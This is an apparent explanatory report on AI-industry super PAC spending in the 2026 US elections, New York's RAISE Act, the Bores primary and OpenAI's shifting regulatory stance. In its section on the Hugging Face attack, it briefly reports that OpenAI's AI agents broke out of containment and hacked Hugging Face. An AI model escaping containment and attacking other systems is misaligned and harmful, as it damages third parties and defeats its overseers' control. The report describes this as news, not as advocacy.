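Its advertisements don't always mention AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 airing one that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It came closest to the subject when it mentioned his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Gober won his primary, but voters who liked the advertisement were not voting for federal preemption, and most had no way of knowing that preemption was the reason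 it ran.

### Payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who funds them. On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Think Big and American Mission hid their spending by sending payments through shell companies set up for that purpose (Campaign Legal Center, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

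Each committee sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations, over $10 million in total in the first months of 2026. The corporations registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centers as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center finds it inconceivable that such new and unknown companies did all the work attributed to them. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, it argues that they must have hired established vendors and that the law requires the committees to name those vendors.

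The complaint concerns the network's suppliers, not its donors, whose names are public. Without the suppliers' names, outsiders cannot check whether the network's own consultants are among those making money from it, or whether a firm is working for both a super PAC and the candidate it supports, which can be a sign of illegal coordination. The complaint does not show that either has happened.

The practice continued after the complaint. The Intercept found that by late October the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). The network did not respond to its request for comment. The FEC had only two members that month, too few to act on the complaint.

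### The retreat before November

The two main AI networks, Leading the Future and its rival Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Public First has received money from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. The networks spent much less afterward. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races while holding $34 million in cash. Sledge found that 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

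The campaign finance and industry observers Sledge interviewed thought the PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

Part of the pattern also has a less embarrassing explanation. In a district that always votes for one party, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it, so the same advertising budget has more influence. A network that wants allies in both parties also has little reason to care which party wins the close seats. But this doesn't explain why the network left so much money unspent. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested that the biggest spending might still be to come.

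### The results for both networks

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, by White's count. That figure includes groups outside the two networks, such as the conservative Alliance for a Better Future. About $50.2 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. Much of the Democratic money was spent for or against Bores in a Democratic primary, so the split does not show that the industry wanted a Democratic Congress.

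The network spent the most supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, and the tracker later listed $5.2 million. About half came from Building the Future, which started running advertisements only in mid-October. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

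The table combines Sataua's race-by-race tally for Fortune with White's (2026) *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. It covers the competitive races in which either network had spent money on a candidate on the November ballot.

| Race | Network and candidate | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
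| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
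| Colorado, 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |

In these races, Leading the Future spent about $5.9 million on candidates who lost and $260,000 on one who won. Buckhout won her North Carolina primary in March, and Axios thought at the time that the victory all but guaranteed her a seat. Public First did somewhat better, succeeding in two of four races. One success was the defeat of Evans, who had sent the Commerce Department state AI laws he wanted on its "onerous" list.

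Stan reports that WIRED put Leading the Future's general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. In White's tally, the least favorable to the industry, the industry-backed side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But that tally combines AI and crypto money, and most of the losses in dollars came from one race, the $64 million crypto campaign in Ohio. Alliance for a Better Future, which belongs to neither AI network, backed the losing candidates in four of the nine races.

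These tallies cannot show that AI money hurt the candidates who received it. Democrats won both chambers, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Most Republicans in close races would have struggled regardless of who funded them. South Carolina offers the strongest evidence of a backlash, because Andrews made data centers part of her campaign and, on the same day, voters across the country rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

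### Why a high win rate says little

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the crypto network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

If Fairshake had picked its candidates in those 18 close races at random, it would have won nine on average. Together with the 74 favorites, that would have given it a win rate of 90 percent, barely below the advertised figure. A PAC can raise its win rate as much as it likes by sending small checks to candidates who are going to win anyway. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to backing candidates who lost.

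The model's most important success, the defeat of Sherrod Brown, was also reversed in November. Brown won the Ohio Senate special election even though crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him from returning. The threat that Fairshake relied on and Leading the Future borrowed is less frightening now that its best-known target has won.

The same caution applies to Leading the Future's account of its own record. In the spring it claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, told Fox News that "our recent success across other primaries has allowed us to expand our footprint". The Texas seats were safely Republican. In Illinois, Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups together had "spent big and lost often". Both accounts can be true, because the groups backed several candidates there and the network could choose which races to mention.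 According to another Fortune article (2026), by late June the AI groups were getting very little in return for their spending across 35 elections. Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress told the magazine it was still early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

Public First was just as selective, calling the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" although two Republicans it had backed lost.

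The network was paying for more than wins in close races. A member from a safe seat has the same vote on preemption as one who barely won, and may serve longer. The spending will have worked if those members support a federal law that overrides state AI laws, or if other legislators decide against writing a bill like the RAISE Act because they remember what happened to Bores. Election results don't measure either effect. The network still has enough cash for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.

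## The 2026 primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future spent more against Alex Bores than on any other candidate, and its rival Public First spent more supporting him than on anyone else. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on catastrophic risk from AI. On June 23, 2026, he lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman. The race is the clearest test of the two networks because they spent millions for and against the same candidate. The result is hard to interpret, however, because Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act.

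### The RAISE Act and the governor's rewrite

The version of the act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The bill's text, published by the New York State Senate, also required developers to write a safety protocol that included tests of whether a model could be misused or escape their control.

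The trade groups NetChoice and American Innovators Network failed to stop the bill in the legislature and then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, said the bill and several others would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one.

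Reporters could document only a small amount of spending on advertising. American Innovators Network spent almost $60,000 on Google ads and up to $70,000 on Facebook ads in the summer of 2025, some with a form letter for viewers to send to the governor (Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). Field (2025) found in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that a group of technology companies and universities spent at most $25,000 more just before Hochul signed the bill. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said the industry had spent millions on lobbying. He may be right, since lobbyists cost far more than online ads, but the large companies were also lobbying on other bills.

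The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Conway also donated to Think Big, the Leading the Future super PAC that attacked Bores. The fundraisers don't prove that he or Tech:NYC changed the governor's mind. Her stated reason was that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

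In December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the act on December 19, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The table compares the two versions with SB 53, drawing on Hunton, the amended text from the New York State Senate, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

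| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of unreasonably dangerous models | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Developers with the main duties | $100 million or more spent on computing power | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Size of disaster covered | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as amended RAISE Act |
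| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million |

Legislators recovered some of what Hochul's draft had removed. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. They also won a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers will fund the office, which may require further reports from them.

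The final act defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the original bill did. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), it covers smaller disasters and no longer requires the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. But the wider definition matters much less without the ban on release, because the state will learn more about dangerous models but have no power under the act to keep them off the market. The revenue test also exempts start-ups that spend heavily on training but earn little, along with many Chinese developers.

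Gounardes called the amended act "the strongest law in the country". The San Francisco Public Press called it nearly indistinguishable from California's in its effect. The faster reports and the new office go beyond California's law, but the Public Press's description is more accurate about what a developer must do before releasing a model. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company had to comply with it before New Yorkers voted.

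Leading the Future supports this final version of New York's law, so its campaign against Bores is probably a response to the ban on release in his original bill or to his promise to regulate AI in Congress.

### The advertisements

Bores was running to succeed Jerry Nadler, a longtime Democratic congressman. Bores is a former computer engineer who worked for the data company Palantir and has said he quit over its work on immigration enforcement. City & State (2026) reported that by January 2026 Think Big had spent nearly $120,000 on a first ad against him and $326,000 on another attacking his work with Palantir. Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the Palantir ad made false statements, but Think Big did not back down.

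The attack was odd coming from this network, whose donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) says the network opposes Bores because of his AI legislation. But attacking him for wanting to regulate AI would have been risky, because 57 percent of voters in an NBC News poll that March said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. A past connection to immigration enforcement was more likely to hurt him with Manhattan Democrats.

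The FEC reports list each ad's cost and format but not its message, so they can't show how many of the later ads dealt with AI. Bores made AI regulation a key part of his campaign, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating the industry.

Think Big had spent $1.2 million against Bores by mid-February, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Public First's support for him came later. On February 19, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported the first $450,000 from Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. In the last days of the campaign, this PAC was buying television time, digital and newspaper ads, billboards and a billboard truck.

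Anthropic had barred Public First from spending the company's gift on elections, though reporters often described the race as OpenAI against Anthropic. OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores, but employees of both companies gave directly to Bores's campaign. Before the primary, Transformer counted $186,000 from Anthropic employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees.

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third of eight candidates with 10 percent, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be taking his cues from either of them.

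### Why the spending figures differ

Published totals for spending against Bores are very similar because nearly all of the money came from Think Big. Totals for spending in his favor vary more, since they stop at different dates and include different groups. Jobs and Democracy PAC was the largest group supporting him, and smaller super PACs included You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, funded another pro-Bores effort.

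The *24/48 Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures* filed by Think Big (2026) and the Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) show spending as of about two weeks before the vote. City & State (2026) later gave Politico's tally, and Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) included all the super PACs that favor AI safety rules in its count. The latest figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its *Think Big* page (2026).

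| Count | Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted in his favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEC filings | Early June | $6.5 million | $3.9 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Brown and colleagues | June 17 | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic; Larsen's $3.5 million pledge is extra |
| City & State, from Politico | After the primary | About $8 million | About $18 million | Anthropic-linked super PACs and one funded by Larsen |
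| Rogelberg | June 26 | $8 million | $19 million | All pro-safety super PACs |
| Sledge | October 29 | $21.3 million for both sides | Included in the previous figure | Public First's network |
| Transformer | December 1 | $8.16 million | $15.03 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC |

If Think Big accounts for $8.16 million of Sledge's total, Public First spent about $13.1 million. That matches the roughly $13 million NOTUS reported after the primary but is about $1.9 million less than the roughly $15 million reported by Transformer and Stan.

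Some of the gap may be double counting. In the Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), its treasurer told the FEC that a refunded digital ad purchase still appeared as spending because of how the filing software handles amendments. That report covered April 1 to June 3, before the PAC had spent most of its money, so the refund can't explain the whole difference. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* also lists six digital purchases of $294,142 between June 15 and June 17 and five of $114,285 on June 16, but it doesn't show whether these are separate purchases or the same ones filed more than once.

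The best estimate is therefore that groups spent $8.2 million against Bores and $18 million to $19 million for him, including $13 million to $15 million from Public First. Gothamist put outside spending from all sources, not just AI, at more than $39 million. That total includes $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg in support of Lasher, who once worked for him.

The filings also show that Think Big spent its money much earlier than Jobs and Democracy PAC. Think Big had spent almost four fifths of its money by June 8. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent less than a third by June 5, including that day's purchases, so it spent $9 million to $11 million in roughly the last two weeks of the race.

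### Whether the money beat Bores

Bores lost by four points, a margin small enough that the attack ads could have decided the race. But his supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one, and Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Most of the Democratic establishment supported Lasher, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026), while Bores had strong union support. Jewish Insider called the candidates' views on Israel a key focus of the race. Lasher was also the favorite, so the ads aren't needed to explain his win.

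Some of Bores's allies think the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Calvin pointed out that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the defeat. When Axios asked about it, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

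Polling supports part of Calvin's account. On May 21 an Emerson College poll had Bores nearly tied with Lasher, according to *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district* (2026). Bores was therefore a serious contender before Public First spent most of its money, so its final ads are unlikely to explain his rise. But the rise could have come from the backlash, his union support, or voters getting to know him. After the poll, Public First's PAC spent at least $9 million more, and he still lost by four points. The late ads may have done little, or they may have kept him from losing by more while Bloomberg's money helped Lasher. The difference between the poll and the result could also be ordinary polling error.

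There is less evidence that AI safety decided many votes. Rogelberg reports that Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had gained more in importance to voters than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. The survey was not specific to Manhattan, where voters had seen far more about AI than most Americans. The race did make Bores nationally known as an advocate of AI regulation.

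Polls that followed the same voters through the campaign could distinguish between these explanations if they recorded which ads each voter saw, what the voter thought of Bores before and after, and why the voter chose a candidate. If the attack worked, his ratings should have fallen most among people who saw the Palantir ad. If it backfired, his new supporters should have mentioned the super PAC or AI when asked why they switched. If neither side's money mattered much, views on Israel, endorsements and union ties should have predicted votes about equally well among people who saw many ads and people who saw few.

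### What the result changed

The result probably changed little about how the district's representative would vote on AI. Lasher cosponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on building data centers, and promised after his win to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million, and the nominee still wants to regulate AI. But cosponsoring a state bill takes less commitment than writing one, and Lasher's cosponsorship doesn't show whether he would accept a federal law that overrides the act. With Bores's defeat, Public First lost a potential member of Congress who had technical training and AI as his main cause. It also lost what Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress described as the chance to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation.

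Like Molly White, Kovacevich saw the attack as partly a warning to other politicians. He thought Public First was also signaling that it would support anyone who led a push for regulation.

Researchers could look for a deterrent effect by comparing the AI bills of legislators who plan to run for higher office with those of legislators who don't, before and after the attack on Bores. Early signs suggest that any deterrent effect was limited. Illinois passed a stricter law on frontier developers after Think Big had been attacking Bores for months, though the nearly unanimous vote gave individual legislators some protection. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia criticized AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate and won on the same day Bores lost.

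## OpenAI: company policy and its president's money

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped pay for the ads against Alex Bores. Three weeks before Bores lost his primary, OpenAI asked Congress to base a federal law partly on his RAISE Act. The company says Brockman's donation was personal and separate from its own policy. Its dealings with lawmakers fit that account fairly well in 2026, but not in 2025, when Brockman gave the money.

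The table lists the main positions that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have taken on rules for frontier developers.

| Date | Proposal | OpenAI's position | What it would require of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Federal licensing agency | Altman proposed it | Get a license for its most capable models |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Opposed | Meet safety duties before training its largest models |
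| March 2025 | Federal preemption with a voluntary framework | Proposed | Nothing compulsory |
| August 2025 | California's SB 53 | Asked for other ways to comply | Publish safety plans, report incidents |
| Spring 2026 | Illinois's SB 3444 | Supported, then dropped | Publish safety reports in return for protection from lawsuits |
| Spring 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Supported | Publish safety plans, report incidents, hire an outside auditor |
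| June 2026 | Federal blueprint | Proposed | Much the same, plus a federal evaluation that cannot block a release |

### From licenses to a voluntary framework

In a February 2015 blog post, before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. On May 16, 2023, he asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a federal agency that would license work on the most capable models and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction.

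The licensing agency Altman proposed could have stopped OpenAI's work, and no state law passed since then gives a regulator that power. But Altman risked little by proposing it. No licensing bill was close to passing, and a licensing requirement might have kept out smaller rivals that couldn't afford to qualify, so some critics suspected regulatory capture.

SB 1047 was a better test because it had a real chance of becoming law. OpenAI opposed it, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that Congress should regulate frontier safety and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The preference for a federal rule was consistent with Altman's testimony. Wiener replied that he too would rather leave the matter to Congress, but that Congress had not acted.

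In March 2025, less than two years after Altman had proposed compulsory licenses, OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement in a submission to the White House. Companies that chose to work with the federal government would get relief from state AI laws in return. That May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

OpenAI may have stopped asking for licensing partly because the new administration disliked strict rules and was unlikely to agree to it. That would not explain why OpenAI also wanted the federal government to remove state requirements that were much lighter than licensing.

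OpenAI took a similar position on SB 53. In August 2025 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with the federal government. The European code has substantial safety requirements, so OpenAI was not asking for a complete exemption. But its proposal would have left California enforcing commitments that companies had made to the EU or the federal government. The enacted law was narrower, letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

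### Two Illinois bills

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444. The bill would have shielded a frontier AI developer from liability for mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage if it had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims can normally win a negligence case by proving that a company failed to take reasonable care, but under SB 3444 that would not have been enough to hold a developer liable for these harms if it had published its reports.

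One argument for such a shield is that a single verdict after a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, and fear of that might keep careful companies from releasing useful models. But the prospect of paying damages is also one of a company's main reasons to be careful.

SB 3444's liability shield mattered only if a catastrophe happened, so a developer that expected none would have gained little from it. OpenAI's support for the bill is therefore evidence that the company did not want to pay for the kind of disaster Altman had described, but it is not evidence that his warnings were insincere.

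Employees told OpenAI they were disappointed. Within weeks the company had stopped supporting SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law that requires outside audits, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The endorsement risked little, because SB 315 passed almost unanimously and OpenAI already had to follow a similar law in California. But the audit requirement was new, and OpenAI could have pressed the governor to remove it, as the industry had done with the ban on dangerous releases in New York's RAISE Act.

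In its public policy agenda, OpenAI now describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as common frameworks that states should align around. A year earlier, it had asked for federal relief from state laws.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI set out its plan for a federal law in early June 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The plan relies on what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which states would first pass similar laws on frontier safety, and Congress would then copy the common parts into a federal statute and preempt state laws that address the same risks. OpenAI names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ones to copy. States would keep their power over other matters, such as the environmental effects of AI and the protection of young people.

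This addresses the main objection to the 2025 moratorium, that it lacked a federal rule. It also gives OpenAI a reason to lobby the states, because whatever the states agree on may become federal law. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported in September that the company had hired more people for state policy work, including a former aide to Georgia's Republican House speaker. Axios also credited OpenAI with influencing the transparency laws in California and New York.

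According to Axios, Lehane's idea can work even if Congress does nothing, because similar rules in a few large states create a national standard in practice. In July, Lehane wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states were already aligning. If he is right, the patchwork argument for preemption gets weaker, because a company that complies with California's rules already does most of what New York and Illinois require. Preemption would then mainly protect OpenAI from any state that later wanted stricter rules.

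### What the blueprint would require

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology with the same title as the blueprint, goes through OpenAI's text clause by clause. If Congress enacted it, OpenAI would have to:

- test its frontier models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI;
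- publish a safety framework and reports on how it assesses and handles those risks, with redactions for security and trade secrets;
- hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance;
- report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and secure the weights of unreleased models;
- submit its most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before releasing them to the public, and publish what CAISI found and how the company responded.

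The three state laws already contain most of the first four duties. The federal evaluation would be new, and so would periodic assessments by CAISI-certified outside organizations. Those assessments would cover models a developer uses internally as well as those it sells, which matters because a company could lose control of a model before releasing it.

The evaluation would begin only after CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would then test each new model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. If it missed a deadline set by Congress, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overworked. She suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead.

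Suppose CAISI tested a new OpenAI model and concluded that it would probably escape human control. Under the blueprint, OpenAI could publish the finding with its own reply and release the model anyway. Khan points out that the remaining penalties would come too late, because a lawsuit would not undo a loss-of-control disaster. The agency Altman proposed in 2023, by contrast, could have revoked OpenAI's license.

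OpenAI would withhold this power because it sees a different danger in having a single gatekeeper. Altman told Politico in October that AI could lead to catastrophe if people lost control of it, or if a few companies, people or countries gained too much power through it. He said he wanted a pragmatic course between the two (ИноСМИ's *Потеря контроля* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview). Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a government censor between a company and its customers, but notes that the blueprint's approach removes the only hard stop.

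The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but addressing it does not require leaving CAISI powerless. A power limited to emergencies, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would give the government little control over ordinary releases.

The blueprint is also vague about liability. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" for severe harm, but it could argue that the safe harbor in SB 3444 was not a blanket one because it protected only developers that published their safety reports. Khan says Congress would have to decide whether following the federal rules protected a company from lawsuits or only counted as evidence that it had been careful. She also warns that Congress could override state laws before the federal system was ready, an objection that applies to the House bills too.

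### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lehane told reporters in September that OpenAI was backing two bipartisan bills that would require AI companies to undergo independent audits, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The FRONTIER Act fits that description. If it is one of the two, OpenAI has endorsed giving the federal government the power to halt a release, a power that OpenAI's own blueprint had left out.

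Altman went further on liability in the October interview, calling for a new system of responsibility for companies whose models carry out cyberattacks on their own. He also said OpenAI would be responsible in some form if its models did harm during training (ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), another translated article on the interview). Six months earlier, the company had supported a bill to limit its liability. The attack had since made the danger harder to dismiss, but it had also made some new rule likely, which gave OpenAI an interest in helping to write it.

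OpenAI still accepts more risk than Anthropic does. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Altman as willing to "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, which he said he would not give up for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. But he said the world should not accept a serious loss of control. This distinction fits the blueprint's focus on severe risks, but not its provision that the developer makes the final decision even about those risks.

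### Lehane and the founding of Leading the Future

Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in September 2025. The network wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, which OpenAI had also lobbied for that summer. Leading the Future and its nonprofit, Build American AI, later ran a $10 million campaign for preemption.

Lehane was among those who advised the founders on setting up the super PACs and Build American AI. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. The claim comes from unnamed sources, but neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when Transformer asked. According to Fortune, Vlasto was a spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake and had worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York.

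OpenAI acknowledges that the founders consulted Lehane but says he has no current involvement. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". He also said OpenAI was not keen on some of the network's tactics.

Lehane told CNN that OpenAI gives none of its own money to PACs or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wants to keep control of its political spending, KION reported. This is a sensible reason, but it does not indicate disagreement with the groups' positions.

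### The staff protest

By the spring of 2026, many OpenAI employees were objecting to the link with Leading the Future. One employee told Transformer that they pressed Lehane to clarify the link in a tense meeting in May. On June 1, Kwon gave staff a preview of a public statement, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages.

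In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI says that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views." The company says that it has never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has any view into its operations. It says employees may give to whomever they like but speak only for themselves. It also criticizes astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one, and promises to be open about any change in its approach. The statement does not mention that Lehane had advised the network's founders.

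Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as intended, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher there, said OpenAI could now show the statement to congressional staff. His remark suggests that people in Congress had assumed the network spoke for OpenAI, which would make it harder for the company to argue for different policies.

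Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven other employees gave more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of this. He gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, one of the super PACs supporting Bores, and $28,000 to three candidates, including Bores. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

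Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found the same split among OpenAI's top-donating employees, who gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. These gifts are weak evidence of what the average OpenAI employee thinks, since few people can afford to give $200,000 to a super PAC. The gifts to Guardrails Alliance came to less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given the other side. But the donors included people whose job is to study the dangers of OpenAI's models, and the company cannot easily replace them.

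About ten days after the June 1 statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction. He wrote that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time." He never announced the decision publicly, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times reported it on September 30.

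### Whether the gift was personal

The best evidence for OpenAI's defense is that federal filings list the $25 million under the names of Greg and Anna Brockman, and a direct gift from the company would have been hard to hide. By the time of the Bores race, OpenAI's policy also differed from that of the network's other main donors. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, while the American Innovators Network, a trade group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed both that bill and the RAISE Act.

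OpenAI also applied its rule on personal giving to employees on the other side. If Brockman's gift counted as OpenAI's, Cerón Uribe's would too.

The comparison is limited, though, because Brockman, unlike Cerón Uribe, can help set company policy. Brockman signed the White House Accord for OpenAI in September 2026. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that top executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company". He said boards should consider the consequences when a gift overlaps with the company's regulatory interests. Brockman's gift overlapped almost completely with OpenAI's interests in 2025.

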